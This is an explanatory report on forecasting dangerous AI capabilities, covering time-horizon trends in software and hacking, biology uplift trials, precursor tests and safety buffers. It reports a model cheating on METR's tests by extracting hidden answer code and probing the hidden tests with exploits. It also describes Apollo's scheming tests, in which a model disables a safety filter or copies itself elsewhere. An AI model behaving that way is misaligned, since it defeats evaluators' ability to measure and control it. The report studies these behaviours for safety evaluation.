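The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after first reaching 50%, and 99% about four years after.

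For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the theory gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to the measured 15. For Claude Opus 4.5, its estimate was far too high. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original suite. From that figure, the theory gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured one was 27 minutes. The table compares the theory with the logistic curve that passes through both measured points.

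| Task length | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 30% |

At the constant rate, Opus 4.5 would fail 6% of half-hour tasks, but it failed about 20%. The ranking of models can also depend on which success rate is used. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, was much shorter than Opus 4.5's, but that its 80% horizon, 32 minutes, was slightly longer.

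On long tasks the error goes the other way, which matters for an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would succeed at 16-hour tasks 10% of the time. On the logistic curve, its success rate doesn't fall to 10% until tasks are more than 200 hours long. METR's suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so no data support the 200-hour figure. A forecast of when a model will first succeed at a very long task therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve.

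### Why the curves are flat

Some of the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons may come from the curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

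Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both of the largest changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be 0.29 times its 50% horizon, close to the 0.32 that Ord derives from a constant failure rate. That is an extreme case, but it makes the 27-minute figure weaker evidence against a constant failure rate.

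Ord has abandoned the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate during a task. Gus Hamilton later fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and found that a falling rate fit best. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents do worse than his constant-rate model suggests on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

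*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of one hour on the hard half of the tasks and 16 hours on the easy half. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is about three hours. Its 80% horizon is 40 minutes, compared with the 58 minutes that the constant-rate formula would give. The agent completes 32% of ten-hour tasks on average, but 65% of the easy ones and 0.1% of the hard ones.

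Repeated runs of the same task provide more information because they show how often an agent succeeds twice. Zhao applied this idea to METR's public data. The results for five frontier models on the original suite contradict a falling failure rate, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. On the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao adds that the pattern could mean that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on or that human time is an imprecise measure of difficulty. Distinguishing these explanations would require experiments that vary the length of the same task.

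The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters more for forecasting than its cause. If horizons double every seven months, Ord's theory implies that models take about a year to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length. With the gap measured for Opus 4.5, they would take about two years.

### Eight months, then 4.7, then neither

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to hacking. Its tasks test separate skills, such as reverse engineering and exploiting web applications, and the longest takes an expert an estimated 12 hours. Experts have timed just over a third of the tasks, and the other lengths are estimates. AISI reports 80% horizons and limits each run to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time.

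In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and the UK government publicised that figure with AISI's first trends report. By February 2026, AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In May, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. It did not know whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

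The error in months can only be estimated roughly, because AISI's text states only one horizon, 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the token limit, and that GPT-5.5 had done so on five of the six. Mythos Preview's results suggest an 80% horizon of around eight hours, but six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that length, so the table also includes a more cautious figure of four hours.

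| Assumed 80% horizon in May 2026 | Date predicted by 8-month doubling | Date predicted by 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | May 2028 (two years late) | April 2027 (11 months late) |
| 8 hours | January 2029 (32 months late) | August 2027 (15 months late) |

These dates assume that Sonnet 4.5 lay on the trend line, which may not be exactly true. AISI also warned that its fitted curve was "not a future prediction", so the errors come from using it as one. They are still large compared with the warning time governments hope to get. The February revision alone made the predicted date for an eight-hour horizon more than a year earlier, and the new models still arrived well before the revised date.

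The trend had also looked stable, since leaving out any single model changed the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even the 4.1-month estimate would have predicted the eight-hour horizon more than a year after it was reached. This check can show whether one past model dominates the fit, but not whether the next model will depart from the trend.

The published trend describes models working under a token limit, which an attacker need not impose. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. When AISI lifted the limit, GPT-5.5 solved its one remaining long task on every attempt.

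In a separate study, the safety research firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive hacking, working with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon for hacking had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Opus 4.6 had a hacking horizon of about three hours, a quarter of its horizon on METR's broader suite. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that fourfold difference is almost a year of progress. Forecasters who want to predict when models will gain a hacking capability therefore need a horizon measured on hacking tasks.

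A model's time horizon does not determine whether it will succeed at a particular task. Opus 4.6's horizons on METR's suite imply about 42% success on 20-hour tasks, but it failed all ten runs of The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

### When models outgrow the tasks

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to build and to time. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people successfully completing just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as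 60%.

A few tasks can therefore change a result substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because the model had done so well on five machine-learning research tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

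Cheating then made the problem much worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and on others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
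|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

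For most software work, cheating is a failure because the customer does not get a working program. It is harder to classify in a test of dangerous capabilities. A model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some skill at hacking but not that it can carry out the long task it avoided, and a single time horizon cannot represent both facts.

The trend might not continue in the same form even if the suite were extended. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of every METR task from the results of 26 models. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also changes little over some range beyond 30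 hours, a modest improvement in ability could lengthen horizons sharply. Horizons would grow more slowly if difficulty rose steeply with task length there.

### What a wrong horizon costs in months

Because time horizons grow exponentially, a large error in hours often becomes a small error in dates. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in either direction. By AISI's calculation, METR's 80% horizons have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, so an error of that size moves a forecast date by about four months. But the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol span more than four doublings, or at least 19 months.

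The growth rate is also better established than any single model's horizon. If a suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together, so the slope barely changes. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on tidy tasks and "messier" ones with less feedback, although models did worse on the messy tasks. Before Mythos Preview, AISI's estimate of the growth rate for hacking was close to the one it calculated from METR's software data.

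METR's chart places GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview on one scale, with time horizons ranging from 2 seconds to at least 16 hours, or almost 15 doublings. An ordinary benchmark could not have tracked this progress, since most go from near zero to near their maximum within a few years. A general capability index can also cover many generations of models, but its scores can't be translated into a prediction for a task that nobody has run. With a time horizon, forecasters can make a first guess from an expert's estimate of how long the task would take a human.

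The choice of trend affects distant dates much more than near ones. METR's three doubling times give different dates for a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) when projected from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026.

| Trend used | Doubling time | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |

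All three dates are earlier than the range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025.

A forecaster also has to decide whose time to use when measuring task length. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers to work through real problems in its code. Models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict and were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. The length of a network intrusion is similarly ambiguous, because someone who knows the target network may need an afternoon for work that takes an equally skilled stranger a week. If the task length that models can handle doubles every 4.2 months, a factor of 5 to 18 moves the predicted date by 10 to 18 months.

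## Whether safe proxy tests give warning of real hazards

Even a perfect forecast of a test score gives warning only if the test is closely related to the hazard. Evaluators can't ask a model to help someone release a pathogen, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for dangerous ones. In cybersecurity, a proxy can closely resemble the real task because evaluators can run a whole attack on a practice network. In biology, much of the evidence comes from written questions, and answering them well does not guarantee success in the laboratory.

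### Written tests of virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a widely used written test from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use this ability. For the written tests, ten people without a science background alternated between using several mid-2025 models and using only the internet. On the VCT, they scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them. They had to identify every true statement in a list to get a question right, but they also did better with the models when the researchers gave partial credit.

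Zhang and colleagues report that, across all the tests, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

A model's own score often overstated how well people did when using it. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, but novices using models scored 25%. The benefit of using a model also depended on what other help people had. In a long virology design task where every participant received the key research paper, those without models (58%) did about as well as those with them (53%).

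### 153 novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours each. In the core sequence of tasks, they had to keep human cells alive, assemble two DNA molecules called plasmids, and produce a virus that stood in for a dangerous one.

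| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The result for the core sequence is too uncertain to show whether models helped. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, that interval corresponds to success rates of 1.6% to 17% with models.

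The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but 6.6% of people without models succeeded. At that rate, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring small volumes of liquid and quantifying RNA. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill, they estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, with an 86% probability that the AI models help at all. The researchers added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the original one, so it deserves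 less weight than one planned in advance. The estimate is also for single tasks, but for the core sequence as a whole, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a study should specify the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement, then test whether the true effect is below it. Every interval that Hong and colleagues report for the core sequence ends well below five, which suggests that mid-2025 models did not make these novices five times as likely to succeed. The trial does not show whether a smaller improvement would be acceptable.

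Models appeared to help more with partial progress than with completing tasks. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and a larger share of people with models than without them reached each step except the final step of plasmid assembly. People with models also completed the cell task about six days sooner. With more time, some of this progress might have led to more completions, but the trial could not test that.

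The participants' work was easier than a real attempt because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. However, a determined attacker might learn to use models better than the participants, who had four hours of training. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But heavier use did not predict success on the cell task, so more practice with models might not have helped much.

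### How much of the failure was bad advice

People disagreed about whether the novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill or because the models were not good enough. The answer affects how long the result will stay relevant, since newer models can give better advice but cannot do the physical lab work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), studied this question by analysing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models.

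The reanalysis began with plasmid assembly, where participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 before doing any laboratory work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 of the 77 people in the group produced both plasmids, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many participants had requested several fragments, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. By their last attempt, only 33 people were using the right fragments, and only 29 of those were also using the right assembly method.

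The 12 successes therefore came from 29 people with a workable plan, so the success rate was 41%, not the 21% it would be for 56 people. If better models had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 participants would have produced both plasmids, twice as many as did. This estimate is optimistic because people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

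Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. This gives reason to expect a larger effect from newer models, but no published laboratory trial appears to have measured it in novices using 2026 models. The earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had at most ten participants, too few to settle the question.

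Newer written tests cover more of the planning. *BenchBench-Protocol*, by Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), contains 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 59%, and the other eight models scored between 34% and 47%. In most tasks of a companion test, *BenchBench-Cloning*, by Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026), agents wrote a complete protocol for building a DNA molecule, which a simulator then executed. Even leading models had difficulty combining individual decisions into a valid plan. A simulator could catch the wrong choice of fragments that caused many of the novices to fail, but it could not detect a contaminated dish of cells.

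Hands-on skill may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support. More than half of the novices without models succeeded at the cell task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence.

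### From a trial result to the risk of an outbreak

Experts had expected the models to help much more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core sequence (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The sample was 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

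| | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off for both groups. With so few respondents, this may not be a general pattern, but it is a reason not to rely on specialists' intuition to predict laboratory performance from a written score.

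Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what the trial implied about the hazard itself, defined as a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The forecasters' median estimate of its probability was 0.3% before they learned the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. The median would be 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without them, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with models. So the forecasters thought that a tenfold increase in novices' success, from 5% to 50%, would make an outbreak about four times as likely.

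These numbers link a proxy to a hazard, but they are judgements about an event so rare that nobody can check the link against past cases. The link is also weak because an outbreak depends on many things besides laboratory skill, such as whether anyone wants to cause one.

After seeing the results, the respondents predicted that 7% of novices using models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The later analysis of the participants' notebooks suggests that the 7% figure may be too low. But plasmid assembly is only one of three core tasks, so doubling success there would not necessarily double success on the whole sequence.

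Running a new trial for every model is impractical. The study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to a METR post (2026) by a member of the trial's team. The writer proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether cheaper benchmarks are still a good guide, and using the benchmarks for new models in between.

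Vaccaro and colleagues suggest going further and using benchmark scores to predict the results of trials:

uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Uplift here is people's performance with a model divided by their performance without it, and the β's come from earlier trials. A developer would then need a new trial only occasionally, to check the formula, or when the predicted uplift was worryingly high.

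This would require results from several generations of models. One large laboratory trial gives a single level of uplift, which is not enough to estimate even one β. Written studies can't easily replace the missing trials, because with models of roughly the same generation, novices' scores on the VCT rose more than fivefold while the completion rate in the laboratory did not measurably rise.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want evaluators to show that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before relying on it for a dangerous one. Their example of a sufficient standard is an R² above 0.25 on new data. A proxy that barely met it would leave nearly three-quarters of the variation in performance unexplained, so it would be of little use for estimating when a model will become dangerous.

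### Precursor tests for scheming

Evaluators can also use precursor evaluations, which test for simpler abilities that a model probably needs before it can do something dangerous. If the precursor appears first, developers have time to prepare. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks whether this works for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users.

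In May 2024, Apollo built tests of two precursors of scheming: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know. In one test, a model has to write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocks. The model has to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. In December 2024, Apollo published direct tests of scheming, in which a model discovers that its goal conflicts with its developers' or users' goals and can act on the conflict, for example by copying itself to another computer. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones. The researchers later ran 22 models 100 times on every test.

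Precursor scores would give useful warning if, for example, no model scoring below 0.3 on the precursors scored above 0.1 on scheming. Developers relying on the precursors would miss any model that broke this rule. Apollo Research tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty level and found such misses for many of the pairs that would have been useful. The pairs with few misses were often almost trivially safe because they counted only very high scheming scores, such as those above 0.85.

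Precursor scores were also poor linear predictors of scheming scores. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Solving a hard precursor test often depended on a single unusual insight, such as realising that something was altering the model's own output. Even very capable models rarely checked for this, so they scored zero. On the hard versions, precursor scores were not reliably higher than scheming scores, although precursor tests should be easier than scheming tests.

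Comparisons with general ability suggest another reason for the failure. Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a general capability index, but scheming scores had one of only 0.41, which was not statistically significant. A model may be able to scheme without being inclined to. Apollo acknowledges that its scheming tests partly measure this inclination, which a precursor that tests only ability cannot predict.

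The study was small, and Apollo describes it as less rigorous than a published paper. Other precursors might work better, but Apollo still recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

Brown, Du Toit and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They designed simple tests of three abilities that agents might need for long tasks: persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes only about ten steps correlated strongly with many others that take hundreds.

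If that relation held for new models, evaluators could replace a long test with a very short one. But the highest correlation among several tests is probably partly luck, and the researchers' predictions of SWE-bench scores had large error bars. Also, the target was ordinary software work, which tends to improve with general ability. Apollo's precursors followed general ability too, but its target did not. Together, these results suggest that precursors are most reliable where a general capability score would already give a reasonable forecast.

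### The safety buffer

Developers have used precursor tests to decide how much further they can safely scale a model. If a model fails the tests, the developer presumes that models up to somewhat stronger than it are also safe, a margin called the safety buffer. The developer tests again before using up this buffer, and if the newer model also fails, extends the presumption to still stronger models. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks discussed such a buffer explicitly. OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's relied on it implicitly.

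The buffer works only if developers test often enough. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at six times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) at which its precursor appears, and the developer tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test. By the next test, effective compute has grown almost fourfold, and the dangerous ability will appear after it grows only about another 1.5 times. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the developer has about two months' warning.

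If the true gap is threefold, the dangerous ability can appear about six weeks before the test meant to warn of it. The developer could test more often, but nobody knows in advance how large the gap is.

There may also be no gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe how one underlying improvement could produce both at the same time. Better software around a model can also use up the buffer without further training. In one test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded in 5% of cases. With software from a project called Naptime, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt, and in all of them when it had several attempts.

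*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind tests of existing models: evaluators have considered all the relevant threats, the proxy tasks are valid, and the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. Here, a proxy task is valid if a model must be able to pass it before it can do the dangerous task. Predictions about future models rest on seven assumptions, each of which can fail.

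| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every threat the next models could pose | A model finds a kind of attack that nobody thought to test |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor | A test depends on one odd insight, as in Apollo's hard versions |
| The dangerous ability requires the precursor | An agent reaches the goal by a route that skips it |
| Evaluators bring out the full precursor ability | Better software raises a score from 5% to 71% |
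| The gap between precursor and danger is large enough | Both appear between two tests |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models stronger | A developer improves its training data while evaluators watch only compute |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Models solve a hacking exercise that specialists expected to last the year |

If each of the seven assumptions had an independent 90% chance of holding, all seven would hold only 48% of the time. The chance of missing a danger could be lower than the remaining 52%, because a failed assumption does not always cause a miss. For example, a test for a precursor ability can give useful warning even if the dangerous ability does not strictly require the precursor, as long as the precursor usually comes first.

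Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and stop development if the justifications are inadequate. They also argue that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, so their proposal could stop frontier development even when the tests find nothing alarming. People who think imperfect warnings are good enough will find this standard too strict. Supporters can reply that a developer that cannot explain why its tests would have given warning has no good reason to presume that a stronger model is safe.

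The argument's strength depends on the type of danger. If people might misuse a model, thorough tests before release can still catch a sudden jump in ability, as long as nobody steals the model first. Evaluators may also have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version without safety training. But if a model could cause harm on its own during training or internal use, a test at the end of training may come too late. Developers then depend on forecasts based on weaker models, which Barnett and Thiergart consider unreliable.

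### Safeguards triggered by proxies

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Hindustan Times reports that results on proxy tests such as the VCT influenced these decisions. Zhang and colleagues write that in Anthropic's own trials, models gave novices notable help on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safety measures to Claude Opus 4.

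The companies were therefore acting on proxy results, without a demonstration that a novice could make a weapon from start to finish. This approach relies only on the idea that poor test results are reassuring and that developers should take precautions once that reassurance is gone, so it does not require a forecast of when the danger will arrive. According to the post for METR, biology benchmarks could help to rule out risks while models did worse than experts. Now that models outperform experts on most of them, a high score neither rules out the risk nor shows that it exists.

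Safeguards triggered in this way may come well before they are needed. In the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models appeared to give novices modest help at most. One drawback of adding safeguards early is that models may refuse legitimate scientific questions. But effective safeguards can take months to build, so the METR post recommends starting before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

The post separates the decision about when to start developing safeguards from the decision about when they must work reliably. A proxy that gives warning by an unknown margin can be good enough for the first decision, because starting too early mostly wastes money and effort. It is much less useful for the second, which requires knowing whether the danger has arrived. If a later trial finds that a model helps attackers more than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards if it still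 controls the model, but not once people have downloaded the model's parameters.
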